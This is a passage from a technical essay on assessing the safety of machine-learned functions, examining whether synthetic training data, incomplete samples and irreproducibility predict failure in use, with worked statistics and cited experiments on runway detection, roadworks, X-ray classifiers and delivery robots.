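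Because of this mistake, a contractor could argue that the advisory doesn't apply to its network because the network is deterministic. Meanwhile, a handwritten route planner that tries random routes is non-deterministic, even though its programmer can explain every line.

Defenders of this view need a word for behaviour that is repeatable but hard to predict. The detector may find a pallet in one picture every time and miss it every time in a picture taken a centimetre to the left. The engineer learns nothing new by repeating either test. In ordinary software, testers can often check the edges of a range and assume that the program works properly in between, but Adelard warns that learned models can fail far from any obvious edge. "Non-deterministic" better describes a system that keeps learning in use, since earlier test results may not apply to the current version. Adelard's consultants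 consider it infeasible to justify such systems in most cases.

The hardest objection for this view is that an engineer may be able to read a model that learned from bad data. Suppose a developer replaces the cameras with radar and lets a program learn a single rule from braking trials: stop if an obstacle is closer than 1.3 metres. The robot travels at 2 metres per second. On the dry floor used in the trials it slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs one metre to stop:

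stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre

On a wet floor, the robot might decelerate at half the rate. It would then need 2 metres to stop, and would hit the obstacle at about 1.2 metres per second. The rule is unsafe, even though it is short and readable. An assessor using the Navy score would flag it because the trials were an incomplete sample, but one who looked only at readability would accept it.

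Defenders can reply that readability makes the mistake easy to find. A reviewer who sees "1.3 metres" can do the calculation for a wet floor in a minute. A readable rule is also not enough for Class I under TR 5469, since somebody has to analyse and verify the learned values.

This reply works for a single threshold and familiar physics. It is less convincing for a tree with 200 thresholds that uses vibrations to predict when a bearing will fail, because the reviewer may have no independent way to know what any of the thresholds should be. Salay and Czarnecki warn that decision trees become hard to understand as they grow, as does the TR 5469 committee. Even with the braking rule, the reviewer has to think of wet floors, and an engineer who asks where the trials took place is more likely to think of them.

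## Does simulated or synthetic training data predict failure in use?

The approximation criterion is useful only if functions built from simulations or synthetic data are more likely to fail. Nagy wrote in 2022 that others had identified inaccurate synthetic data as "a main cause" of poor performance after deployment. He was particularly concerned about unrealistic background noise. He gave no figures and didn't say who had identified synthetic data as a cause.

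Testing directly whether synthetic training data predict failure in use would require records of failures in service and their causes. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a function performs worse on real inputs when its training data are synthetic. The answer depends heavily on whether the developer also used real data. Functions trained only on synthetic data often perform much worse than those trained on real data, although some perform as well. Adding synthetic data to real data usually helps or makes little difference.

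### How the gap arises

The *synthetic-to-real gap* is the drop in performance when a function trained on synthetic data is used on real inputs. The 2026 review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* attributes it to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background and scene composition.

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, tested the effect of image appearance by rendering the same landing approaches with five programs, three that use satellite imagery and two flight simulators. They produced about 110,000 images and trained a runway detector on each program's output. The detector trained on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on other X-Plane images but badly on those from the other four programs. The researchers think it had adapted to X-Plane's runway models and textures. A detector trained on all five sources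 did best on average. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) describes another method, randomly varying the details of synthetic scenes, as a way to help a model work on real images.

A simulator can also leave out common objects. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic at German motorway roadworks and built a simulated counterpart in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their daytime recordings contain 26,434 labels for trailers and 193 for cyclists. The simulated set has 34,565 labels for cyclists but none for trailers, which CARLA doesn't include. A detector trained only on the simulated set would therefore have no examples of a vehicle that is common in the real recordings.

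Simulated sensors may leave out the flaws of real ones. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, but a real device blurs the pulse, picks up glare and misses some of the light that arrives in quick succession. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a commercial lidar. Modelling these three effects reduced the copy's typical error by about 1.53 metres, which is more than the warehouse robot's stopping distance on a dry floor.

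Labels also differ, because a simulator computes the position of every object and so labels it exactly. This is mostly an advantage, since real labels contain mistakes. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, calculated their real labels from GPS positions, which could put a box in the wrong place or around a runway hidden by cloud. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) also rates automatic labels as more accurate than manual ones.

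However, a synthetic example may not match its label. If a developer asks an image generator for an X-ray of mild arthritis, the picture gets that label whether or not it shows mild arthritis. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) checked their chest X-ray generator with classifiers trained on real X-rays. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifiers scored 0.88 on real X-rays and 0.81 on generated ones, which suggests that the requested conditions were sometimes harder to recognise in the generated images.

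### Changing only the training data

The most informative experiments train the same model on real data, synthetic data and a mixture, then test every version on the same real cases. The original *LARD* (2023) runway dataset offered little scope for this. Its training set was entirely synthetic, and its test set had 2,221 synthetic images but only 103 real ones. Several recent experiments had more real data:

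- *Runways.* Chigot and colleagues used 1,000 real images from 19 airports and 10,000 flight-simulator images from 199. They tested the detectors on 200 real daytime images from eight other airports.
- *Roadworks.* Xie and colleagues had about 12,000 real frames and 45,000 simulated ones. They set aside a tenth of the real sequences for testing. They trained object detectors and also planners, which choose the car's path.
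- *Chest X-rays.* Moroianu and colleagues used 66,000 real images from one hospital collection and 565,000 synthetic ones. They tested the classifiers on more than 137,000 other real images, from the same collection and four others.
- *Knee X-rays.* Datir, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Real and ChatGPT-Generated Radiographs for Training Deep Learning Models*, used 1,526 real images and the same number from ChatGPT. They tested for arthritis on 1,656 other real images.

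For the detectors, the table gives average precision, the type of score that Paterson and colleagues set for their stop-sign detector. Higher scores are better except in the collision row.

| Real test cases | Measure | Real training data | Synthetic training data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways by day | Average precision, out of 100 | 58.60 | 59.04 | 65.25 |
| Roadworks by day, lidar detector | Mean average precision, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
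| Roadworks by day, one of the planners | Planned paths that hit something | 2.14% | 6.98% | 1.17% |
| Chest X-rays, same collection | AUROC | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Chest X-rays, one outside collection (NIH) | AUROC | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 |
| Knee X-rays | AUROC | 0.758 | 0.563 | 0.782 |

The roadworks detector performed very badly when trained only on synthetic data. The lack of trailers explains little of this. The detector's score is an average over seven types of object, so a zero for trailers could lower it by at most 0.14. The knee classifier trained only on synthetic images also performed poorly, missing 654 of 1,017 arthritic knees, compared with 168 for the classifier trained on real images.

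In both cases, though, the real training data had an advantage because it came from the same source as the test data. The roadworks data came from the same stretch of construction, and the knee data came from the same public collection. In the chest X-ray experiment, the result changed with the source of the test images. The classifier trained on real images did slightly better than the synthetic-only one on the collection that supplied the real training images. On the four outside collections, the synthetic-only classifier did better on three and about the same on the fourth.

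Those synthetic X-rays had the advantage of being more than eight times as numerous as the real ones and covering men and women and different ethnic groups more evenly. The generator had also learned from about 68,000 real X-rays in the same hospital collection, so its output carried over some of their statistics. Even the runway detector trained only on synthetic images started from a network that had learned from everyday photographs, which Chigot and colleagues suggest may explain its good result. A flight simulator approximates reality in a different way from an image generator, but the Navy criterion treats the two alike.

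Real data can transfer badly too. Xie and colleagues also trained detectors on real recordings of ordinary driving, made with similarly arranged sensors. On the daytime roadworks, a detector that combined cameras and lidar scored only 0.08 after this training, compared with 0.14 after training in the simulator. The lidar-only detector did much better after training on ordinary driving (0.45) than after training in the simulator (0.13). An assessor therefore can't assume that real recordings of other situations are a safer choice than simulated recordings of the right one.

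The mixtures did about as well as real data alone, or better. For the lidar detector, most of the improvement came from adding the ordinary driving data. The two real sets together gave 0.78 without simulation, so the simulation added only 0.01. It added 0.04 for each of the two detectors that used cameras. The benefit for the knee classifier was small enough that it could be due to chance.

*Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a larger body of medical research, 160 studies in all, and found similar results. Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse, with a median loss of 10.2% on a standard measure of how accurately they outlined structures in a scan. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the area under the curve, the measure used in the X-ray experiments, by a median of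 4.0%. Only 60 of the studies had a low risk of bias, which makes these small gains less certain.

The rule about synthetic-only training has exceptions. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, the accuracy of leukaemia classifiers on real patients stayed stable as researchers replaced the real training images with synthetic ones, 10% at a time, until no real images were left. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) reports mixed results for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Models trained only on synthetic scans did almost as well as those trained on real scans on one dataset, but clearly worse on another. ChatGPT's knee images were of little use by themselves, but *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) reports that a pneumonia classifier trained on chest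 X-rays from another general-purpose image generator did about as well as one trained on real X-rays.

A function trained only on synthetic data deserves more suspicion than one also trained on real data, but the approximation criterion gives both a point. An assessor could distinguish them by recording the proportion of training data that is real, as well as a yes-or-no answer. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) gives some support for this. For detectors that used a camera sensitive to changes in brightness, performance on real traffic rose roughly in line with that proportion.

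### Simulating what nobody has recorded

The best case for simulation is a condition that is missing from the real training data. Chigot and colleagues tested this with runways at night, when rows of lights replace most of the visible markings and texture. They had no real night images in any training set, so they generated 5,000 synthetic ones to go with 5,000 synthetic daytime images. They then tested the detectors on 200 real night images as well as the 200 from the day:

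| Training data | Real daytime images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both | 66.77 | 43.38 |

The synthetic night images almost tripled the score at night, and the mixed detector also did better by day. It still did much worse at night than by day. Nobody trained a detector on real night images for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the night score could have been.

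The Navy score would give the detector trained only on real data one point, for its incomplete sample, and the detector trained on mixed data two. An assessor who mistook the higher score for greater danger would prefer the real-only detector, which performs worse by day and far worse at night.

Simulation also helped at the roadworks, where adding it to the real training data cut the collision rate by between 18% and 45% across two planners, by day and at night. The real recordings came from one site, while the simulated set had 24 scenarios, half of them with a vehicle in front that hid the signs and barriers. Xie and colleagues counted collisions by comparing each planned path with the recorded positions of vehicles and barriers, not by having a car drive it.

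The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends simulation for hazardous situations that testers can't create live. It also warns that a system could fail because its simulated training data lacks a real feature. People may not notice the omission, because a learned model can be sensitive to details that mean nothing to them. The guidebook therefore calls for live testing and expert review to check the simulated data.

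That check is necessary because synthetic data can simulate the right condition and still not help. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), a detector trained only in clear weather did slightly better in real fog than two detectors trained on synthetic fog. One possible explanation is that night changes a runway so much that even a rough imitation is useful, whereas a clear-weather detector already copes with some fog and only an accurate imitation would improve it. Two experiments are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

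### Measuring how close the approximation is

The criterion records that a developer used an approximation, but not how close it was. In *RealDriveSim* (2025), researchers trained detectors on four synthetic driving datasets and tested them on the same real street photographs. The detectors' mean average precision scores were 9.9, 14.9, 44.1 and 48.6 out of 100. All four would get one point under the criterion, although the best score was almost five times the worst.

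A graded criterion would need a measure of how closely synthetic data match real data, and realistic appearance is a poor measure. In *Clinically-guided Data Synthesis for Laryngeal Lesion Detection* (2025), throat specialists struggled to tell synthetic images from real ones. Yet the detector improved most when the researchers added only 10% more images, and further additions helped less. Datir and colleagues checked their ChatGPT-generated knee images for anatomical errors and rejected none.

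Performance is more informative. The roadworks results allow a rough calculation for the lidar detector. After training in CARLA, it scored 0.97 on simulated test cases and 0.13 on real daytime ones, a drop of 0.84. Part of that drop may simply mean that the real test was harder. The same detector trained on real data scored 0.76 on the real test, so the drop splits into:

0.97 − 0.13 = (0.97 − 0.76) + (0.76 − 0.13) = 0.21 + 0.63

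On this estimate, about 0.21 comes from the harder test and 0.63 from the training data. The split is approximate because the two tests contained different scenes and slightly different types of object.

Matched test cases remove this problem. Each pair consists of a real scene and a synthetic copy with the same objects, viewpoint and lighting. Suppose the delivery robots' developer photographs 500 scenes, some with rain, and has a graphics program reproduce each one. The developer then runs the trained recogniser on all 1,000 images without changing it:

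| | Correct on the photograph | Wrong on the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the synthetic copy | 430 | 50 |
| Wrong on the synthetic copy | 10 | 10 |

The recogniser is right on 480 synthetic copies (96%) and 440 photographs (88%). The gap is 8 percentage points, and only the pairs with different results contribute to it:

gap = (50 − 10) ÷ 500 = 0.08

A standard formula for paired results gives the 95% margin of error:

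1.96 × √(50 + 10 − (50 − 10)² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.03

The true gap is therefore probably between 5 and 11 points. If the programme had decided beforehand to accept a gap of no more than 3 points, the simulator would fail. The developer could then review the 50 scenes that the recogniser got right only in the synthetic version. If 35 of them were rainy, the simulated rain would be the obvious thing to improve.

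The programme should also record how often the two results differ, which is 60 pairs out of 500, or 12%, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the gap between the failure rates. If the recogniser had failed on 50 photographs and on the synthetic copies of 50 other scenes, the gap would be zero even though the results differed in a fifth of the scenes.

Even matching results on real and synthetic images can be misleading. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, give the example of a network that steers correctly in both versions of a scene, using the lane edges in the real image and an oddity in the sky in the synthetic one. To detect this, they find the smallest change to each image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels show what the output depended on,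 and the researchers compare these pixels between the two images.

The researchers tested the method on three driving networks, using synthetic images from ten generators. Similarity between the images or the outputs was a poor predictor of similarity between the maps. The researchers present the comparison as a diagnostic tool, not a safety certificate. After the simpler check of counting right and wrong answers, an engineer could use it to look for agreement that might not last in new conditions.

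All these comparisons need real images, which are hardest to get for the rare and dangerous events where simulators are most useful. The Department of Defense cautions that no method can validate a simulation in conditions without live test data if the system might behave very differently there. Testing across several simulators is an uncertain substitute, because a detector that scores poorly on another simulator's images may still work well in use. In Bougacha and colleagues' runway experiment, the detector trained on X-Plane images did badly on images from every other program. Chigot and colleagues also used X-Plane, and their detector worked as well on real daytime images as one trained on real data. The two experiments used different detectors and images, so their results don't contradict each other.

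Nagy could reply that the criterion was only meant as a screening question. In his 2022 paper, he goes on to ask how closely the approximations fit the physics of the real world in deployment, and how accurate their distribution is. On this reading, a point means that the gap between the approximations and the real world should now be measured. An assessor can also ask the screening question at the requirements stage, while measuring the gap requires a trained function and real test cases.

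This is a good reason to keep the question, but none of the fourteen tasks compares results on matched real and synthetic cases. A programme could add that comparison to Task 8, where Nagy already suggests saving scarce real data for testing. It could set the largest acceptable difference between the two sets of results before anyone sees them.

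## Does an incomplete sample predict failure in use?

A developer who replaces every synthetic picture with a photograph still has only a sample of the inputs the function will receive in use. The sampling criterion gives a point to any function whose training data leave out part of the population, however small that part is. But opinion polls leave out almost everyone and can still be accurate. Whether an incomplete sample is dangerous depends on what it leaves out and why, and statisticians have formulas for some of these effects.

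### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose testers draw *n* independent cases at random from a function's population, and the function passes every one. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 15,000 such tests, the limit is 2 in 10,000. To support a limit of one in a million, testers would need three million tests without a failure.

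The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so the same 15,000 tests support the same limit whether the function will receive a million inputs or a billion. An incomplete sample can therefore be good evidence.

However, the testers must draw the cases at random from the conditions of use. If the delivery robots' recogniser passes 15,000 tests on dry days, and it rains during a tenth of deliveries, the tests support no limit at all for the wet ones. In the worst case, the recogniser fails on all of those, and the limit on its overall failure rate becomes:

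0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

The limit is now one in ten instead of 2 in 10,000, although the number of tests is the same. The limit also depends on whether the tests are independent. If the 15,000 cases are video frames from 50 deliveries, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, which support a limit no lower than 6%.

The test cases must also be absent from the training data. The Navy researchers happened to use 15,000 samples for their mission planner, but those were training data. A model can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on other inputs.

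### Estimating what the sample has missed

The *Good–Turing estimate* uses a sample to estimate how much of the population it has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It needs only a count of the kinds of input that appear exactly once:

chance that the next input is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of examples

For instance, the developer of a supermarket till might record 2,000 pieces of fruit as customers weigh them. If 30 varieties appear exactly once, the chance that the next piece belongs to a variety not yet recorded is about 30 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5%.

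This works because the next customer's fruit is in almost the same position as a piece removed at random from the 2,000. The removed piece's variety would be missing from the other 1,999 only if that piece was one of the 30 singletons.

*STADS* (2018) brought the estimate into software testing, for tools that bombard a program with machine-made inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to reports from people who try out software before its release. They checked it on a simulated program with 20 equally common defects:

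| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance of meeting an unseen defect | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The estimate is slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low. Although it is called an "upper bound", it was too low almost half the time with 25 reports.

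A safety engineer should add a margin to the estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at no more than 0.618 ÷ n, where n is the number of examples. For 2,000 examples, the square root of this limit is about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than the till's estimate of 1.5%.

The count must also come from real use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a curated list with one entry per bug, because every defect would be a singleton and the estimate would be 100%. The opposite mistake is easier to make with training data. A developer who collects 500 pictures of each fruit will have no singletons, so the estimate will be zero no matter how many varieties are missing. Developers often balance their data this way for good reasons, and Nagy's tables for missing and sparse data encourage it. They should calculate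 the estimate from the raw recordings before balancing the data.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to kinds with too few examples as well as those with none. In one of its data sets, two people wore motion sensors during 14 activities. Sorting the 1,533 short recordings by activity gives 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor makes 44, and adding the intensity of movement makes 78. With even finer divisions, the researchers estimated that about 95% of use would fall into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got about the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

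Pal and colleagues see this agreement as evidence that the method works across fields. It is weak evidence, because anyone can raise the figure to 100% by dividing the data until every example is its own kind, and 275 admissions will be spread thinly over any detailed list of diagnoses. The kinds should reflect differences that could plausibly change the function's answer, such as wet and dry streets for the robots, but probably not days of the week.

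Even a well-chosen figure is not a failure rate. If *B* is the share of use that falls into thinly covered kinds, then:

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on thinly covered kinds

With B at 10%, a function that is 98% accurate on well-covered kinds and 60% accurate on the rest has an overall accuracy of 94.2%. If it is instead 97% accurate on the rest, perhaps because the unfamiliar apples look like familiar ones, its overall accuracy is 97.9%, and the gap in the data hardly matters. Pal and colleagues measure how thin the coverage is, but a developer can learn how it affects accuracy only by testing the thinly covered kinds.

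### How the sample was chosen

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

To use this for safety, count each input as 1 if the function fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The averages are then failure rates, and the three terms have the following meanings:

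- **f** is the fraction of the population that is in the sample.
- **σ** is the standard deviation, which measures how much the quantity varies. For a failure rate *p*, it is √(p × (1 − p)).
- **ρ** is the correlation between being in the sample and causing a failure. It is negative if the sample contains too few of the inputs that the function gets wrong.

Suppose a function fails on 10% of its population, so σ is 0.3. Testers have a sample that covers 1% of the population, and difficult inputs were very slightly less likely to get into it, with ρ at −0.005. The error is:

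−0.005 × √(0.99 ÷ 0.01) × 0.3 ≈ −0.015

The testers will measure a failure rate of 8.5% instead of 10%, even if their sample contains millions of inputs. A random sample of only 1,000 inputs would usually be more accurate, with a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points.

Meng also calculates how many random draws a biased sample is worth:

equivalent random draws ≈ f ÷ (1 − f) × 1 ÷ ρ²

For this sample, the answer is 404. A correlation of −0.005 is realistic, since Meng estimated it for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been only as accurate as about 400 random ones.

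For large populations, the formula gives these values:

| Share of the population in the sample | Worth in random draws if ρ is 0.005 | Worth in random draws if ρ is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 404 | 4 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 90% | 360,000 | 3,600 |

Sampling half the population instead of 1% does not reduce the error if the correlation between being sampled and the value measured becomes ten times as strong. Meng compares sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

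This also happens with real surveys. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. Both surveys overestimated vaccination rates. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, was less accurate than the smaller one, with a median of 2,700.

The sampling criterion depends only on whether *f* is below 1. This makes some sense because the error disappears when *f* is exactly 1, although the function itself may still be wrong, as with the X-ray interlock. But a function gets the same point whether its data cover 1% or 99% of the population. It also gets the same point whether the developer chose the data at random or took whatever was convenient, even though the danger comes mostly from how the data are chosen.

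Nagy and Sivapragasam raise the issue elsewhere, but in ways that don't change the score. They want developers to discuss how representative their samples are when justifying the autonomy of a function that nothing else can check, and their subsystem hazard analysis includes questions about how well the training data represent the conditions of use.

This question is hard to answer from the sample alone. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about the correlation ρ, because everything in it was selected. Meng could calculate ρ for 2016 only because the true result was known after the election. For a learned function, the equivalent of that result would be a small random set of inputs from actual use, with verified answers.

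Random samples do have one drawback for safety, which is that they contain few rare cases. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a system that identifies aircraft parts, most of them from aeroplanes. If 2% come from helicopters, the system could get every one of those wrong and still be 97% accurate overall. Testers can avoid this by collecting extra examples of the rare cases and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a function fails on 2 of 1,000 dry scenes and 50 of 1,000 wet ones, and 5% of use is wet:

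0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0044

The function failed on 2.6% of the tests, but its expected failure rate in use is 0.44%. The test sample was uneven, which is harmless because the testers know how they made it uneven.

Meng's formula covers only selection errors, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that using it to judge surveys leaves out every other source of error. For a learned function, the equivalent problem is wrong labels, which choosing the pictures well does not correct. The formula also describes how to estimate an average, and Meng leaves the harder problem of predicting individual cases to a later paper. An engineer can therefore use the formula to judge how far to trust a measured failure rate, but it is a less direct guide to whether the training data will produce a good model.

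### Models moved to new places and conditions

The most direct evidence comes from models tested outside the setting that supplied their training data. Kroll and Berzins describe several that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Early reports on these models were favorable, but every model either worked less well in a different hospital or became less useful over time in the same one, perhaps because the doctors changed. Another possible cause is that care teams differ in how they make and record decisions. If so, training on ten times as many patients from the original hospital would not have solved the problem.

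Moroianu and colleagues measured the effect of such a move on chest X-ray classifiers. When the classifier trained on real images went from its own hospital's collection to the NIH one, its AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.661, losing about 41% of its advantage over guessing. Some of this drop may be because the NIH images were harder to classify. The AUROC of the classifier trained on synthetic images fell by half as much.

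The runway experiment by Chigot and colleagues helps separate the effect of missing training data from the difficulty of the test itself. The detector trained only on real daytime images scored about 43 points lower at night than by day. The detector trained on synthetic day and night images scored almost as well by day and 28 points higher at night. About 28 of the 43 points can therefore be attributed to the missing night images, and the rest may reflect the difficulty of seeing a runway in the dark.

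Some gaps do less harm. In the fog study, training on synthetic fog worked no better than training only in clear weather. Under the sampling criterion, missing fog and missing night data would each score one point.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, extended the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and for a network that finds railway tracks. Both functions did worse on the extended sets, partly because the method favours new examples that lower the score. The lower scores show that the original tests left out difficult cases, but they can't be used to estimate how often such cases would occur on a real road or railway.

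Every function in these experiments learned from an incomplete sample, including those that did well, so incompleteness can't explain why some failed and others didn't. In each of the worst failures, the training data differed from the test conditions in a known way that the developer could have written down beforehand.

### Can anybody list the population?

An assessor can state the population size for the three-speed cart, but not for a robot in a town. Kroll and Berzins distinguish *closed worlds*, where the possible answers are limited in advance, from *open worlds*, where they are not. Recognising which of 40 employees is at the door is a closed problem, while identifying any passer-by is an open one. A system that can choose among *n* categories may still encounter an object that belongs to none of them. Even the closed problem has open-ended inputs, because nobody can list every picture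 a camera might take of those 40 people.

Nobody can calculate *f* or ρ without knowing the population. Engineers reduce the problem by writing an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which they intend the system to work. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a learned component as the range of inputs for which developers design the component's behaviour. The car industry's definition, which Sahu and Carlan quote, includes restrictions on weather, place, time of day and traffic. The robots' domain might be paved streets in one town, in daylight and light rain.

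The developer can then check the data against the description, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The six conditions in the AMLAS stop-sign example produce 1,728. It is easier to check that every *pair* of levels, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, appears somewhere in the data. There are only 183 pairs, and each picture covers 15 of them. However, this check could miss a fault caused by three conditions together.

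A low percentage of covered conditions can overstate how much of actual use a sample misses. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes. The segments covered only 26% of the possible classes and left 3,702 unseen, but four combinations of features accounted for about 95% of the segments, so most of the missing classes may be very rare. An engineer needs to know what share of driving falls into the unseen classes, which the Good–Turing estimate addresses, and whether any of the rare classes are dangerous.

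High coverage percentages also need careful interpretation. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that more than 200,000 recorded scenarios could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions, but only of what the researchers had chosen to list. They left measuring the completeness of the data to future work.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) claims only that, with enough recordings, a developer can be confident of having seen every category above a certain frequency. About 3,000 random recordings give a 95% chance of including a category that makes up one scenario in 1,000, by the same calculation used for failure-free tests. If there could be 1,000 such categories, the developer needs about 9,900 recordings for a 95% chance of including them all. Rarer categories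 may still be missing from the list. *SCOUT* (2025) acknowledges that it is usually impractical to expose a driving system to every unsafe event.

A stated domain also helps only if something can detect when the system has left it. A rain gauge can do this for rain, but detecting a kind of obstacle that nobody thought of would probably require another learned function. The National Academies treat detecting novelty and detecting the limits of the domain as separate learning problems, each needing its own benchmark data. A learned detector would also have been trained on an incomplete sample and would get a point of its own.

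Kroll and Berzins suggest basing the safety argument on explicit assumptions and checking during use that they still hold. If the safety argument for the robots depends on rain being light, heavy rain should trigger an alert or a backup that doesn't depend on the recogniser. This approach is less reassuring for weapons, because an enemy can deliberately create conditions that violate the assumptions.

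### When conditions change after training

A sample can be complete and still go out of date. The cart's three stopping distances cover its whole population, and a table of them is correct until somebody fits different brake pads. The distances in the table are then wrong, even though *f* is still 1 because the data still include all three of the cart's settings.

The National Academies write that traditional machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, and that its methods break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real applications. A failure-rate limit based on failure-free tests has the same weakness. Suppose the robots' recogniser has passed its 15,000 random tests, and then electric scooters become popular in the town. If scooters appear in 5% of deliveries and the recogniser fails on 10% of those, scooters add 0.5 percentage points to the failure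 rate. That is 25 times the limit the tests supported, even if the original sampling was done correctly.

A system can also change the population its data come from. Kroll and Berzins describe software that recommends maintenance for a complex engine. Technicians follow the recommendations, and their work becomes the data for the next version. The new data appear to confirm that the recommended maintenance is necessary, even if the engine would have run just as well with less. More data of this kind won't reveal the mistake. Somebody has to try a different maintenance schedule on a few engines, which is uncomfortable when the engines matter for safety.

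Detecting a change usually requires correct answers for recent inputs. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can get these easily, because the answer is visible a few seconds later. They are harder to get for the robots, since the intended recipient of a missing package may not be around to report it. Kroll and Berzins note that many commercial systems rely on large numbers of people to label data from use, and that companies are tempted to stop because of the expense. They argue that any claim about how well a system's model fits the world should apply only to a stated period. A programme could follow this advice by giving its test results an expiry date and paying in advance for a new random sample to be taken on that date.

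## Reproducibility: would another developer, or another assessor, get the same result?

A test result applies to one trained model. If the robots' developer retrains the recogniser next year, even on the same pictures, the new model may make different mistakes. The Navy researchers touch on this when they ask whether another developer could get different statistics under the same conditions. The answer to this reproducibility question helps an assessor decide whether a function meets the approximation criterion. Assessors need to be consistent too. If two safety engineers would score the same function differently, whether it gets extra analysis depends on who reviews it.

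### What counts as the same conditions

Nagy and Sivapragasam don't say which conditions have to stay the same, and the answer depends on this:

| What stays the same | What the second developer gets |
|---|---|
| Data, program, seed, computer and software versions | An identical model, with some care |
| Data and program | A model with different weights and usually a similar test score |
| Data only | Perhaps a different type of model |
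| Only the written requirement | Different data and a different model |

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it usually determines the network's initial weights and the order in which the program uses the examples. Fixing the seed isn't always enough to get an identical model, because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. On most machines, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

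After an accident, an exact rerun lets investigators confirm which data and program produced the model, but it doesn't show whether the model is good. If "the same conditions" included the seed, a contractor could answer "no" for almost any neural network by fixing the seed and handing over the program.

Keeping only the data the same causes a different problem. If two developers fit the mission planner's Naive Bayes classifier to the same 15,000 simulated samples, both will count the same frequencies and get essentially the same classifier, so the answer is "no". But the samples came from a simulator, which is the criterion's own example of an approximation.

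The last row of the table fits the researchers' purpose best, since they want to know how well the developer's approximations match the real world. On that reading, the answer is "yes" for nearly every learned function, because two developers who start from a written requirement will hardly ever collect or generate the same data. A "yes" shows that the developer had choices, but not whether those choices affect safety.

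### Same data, different seeds

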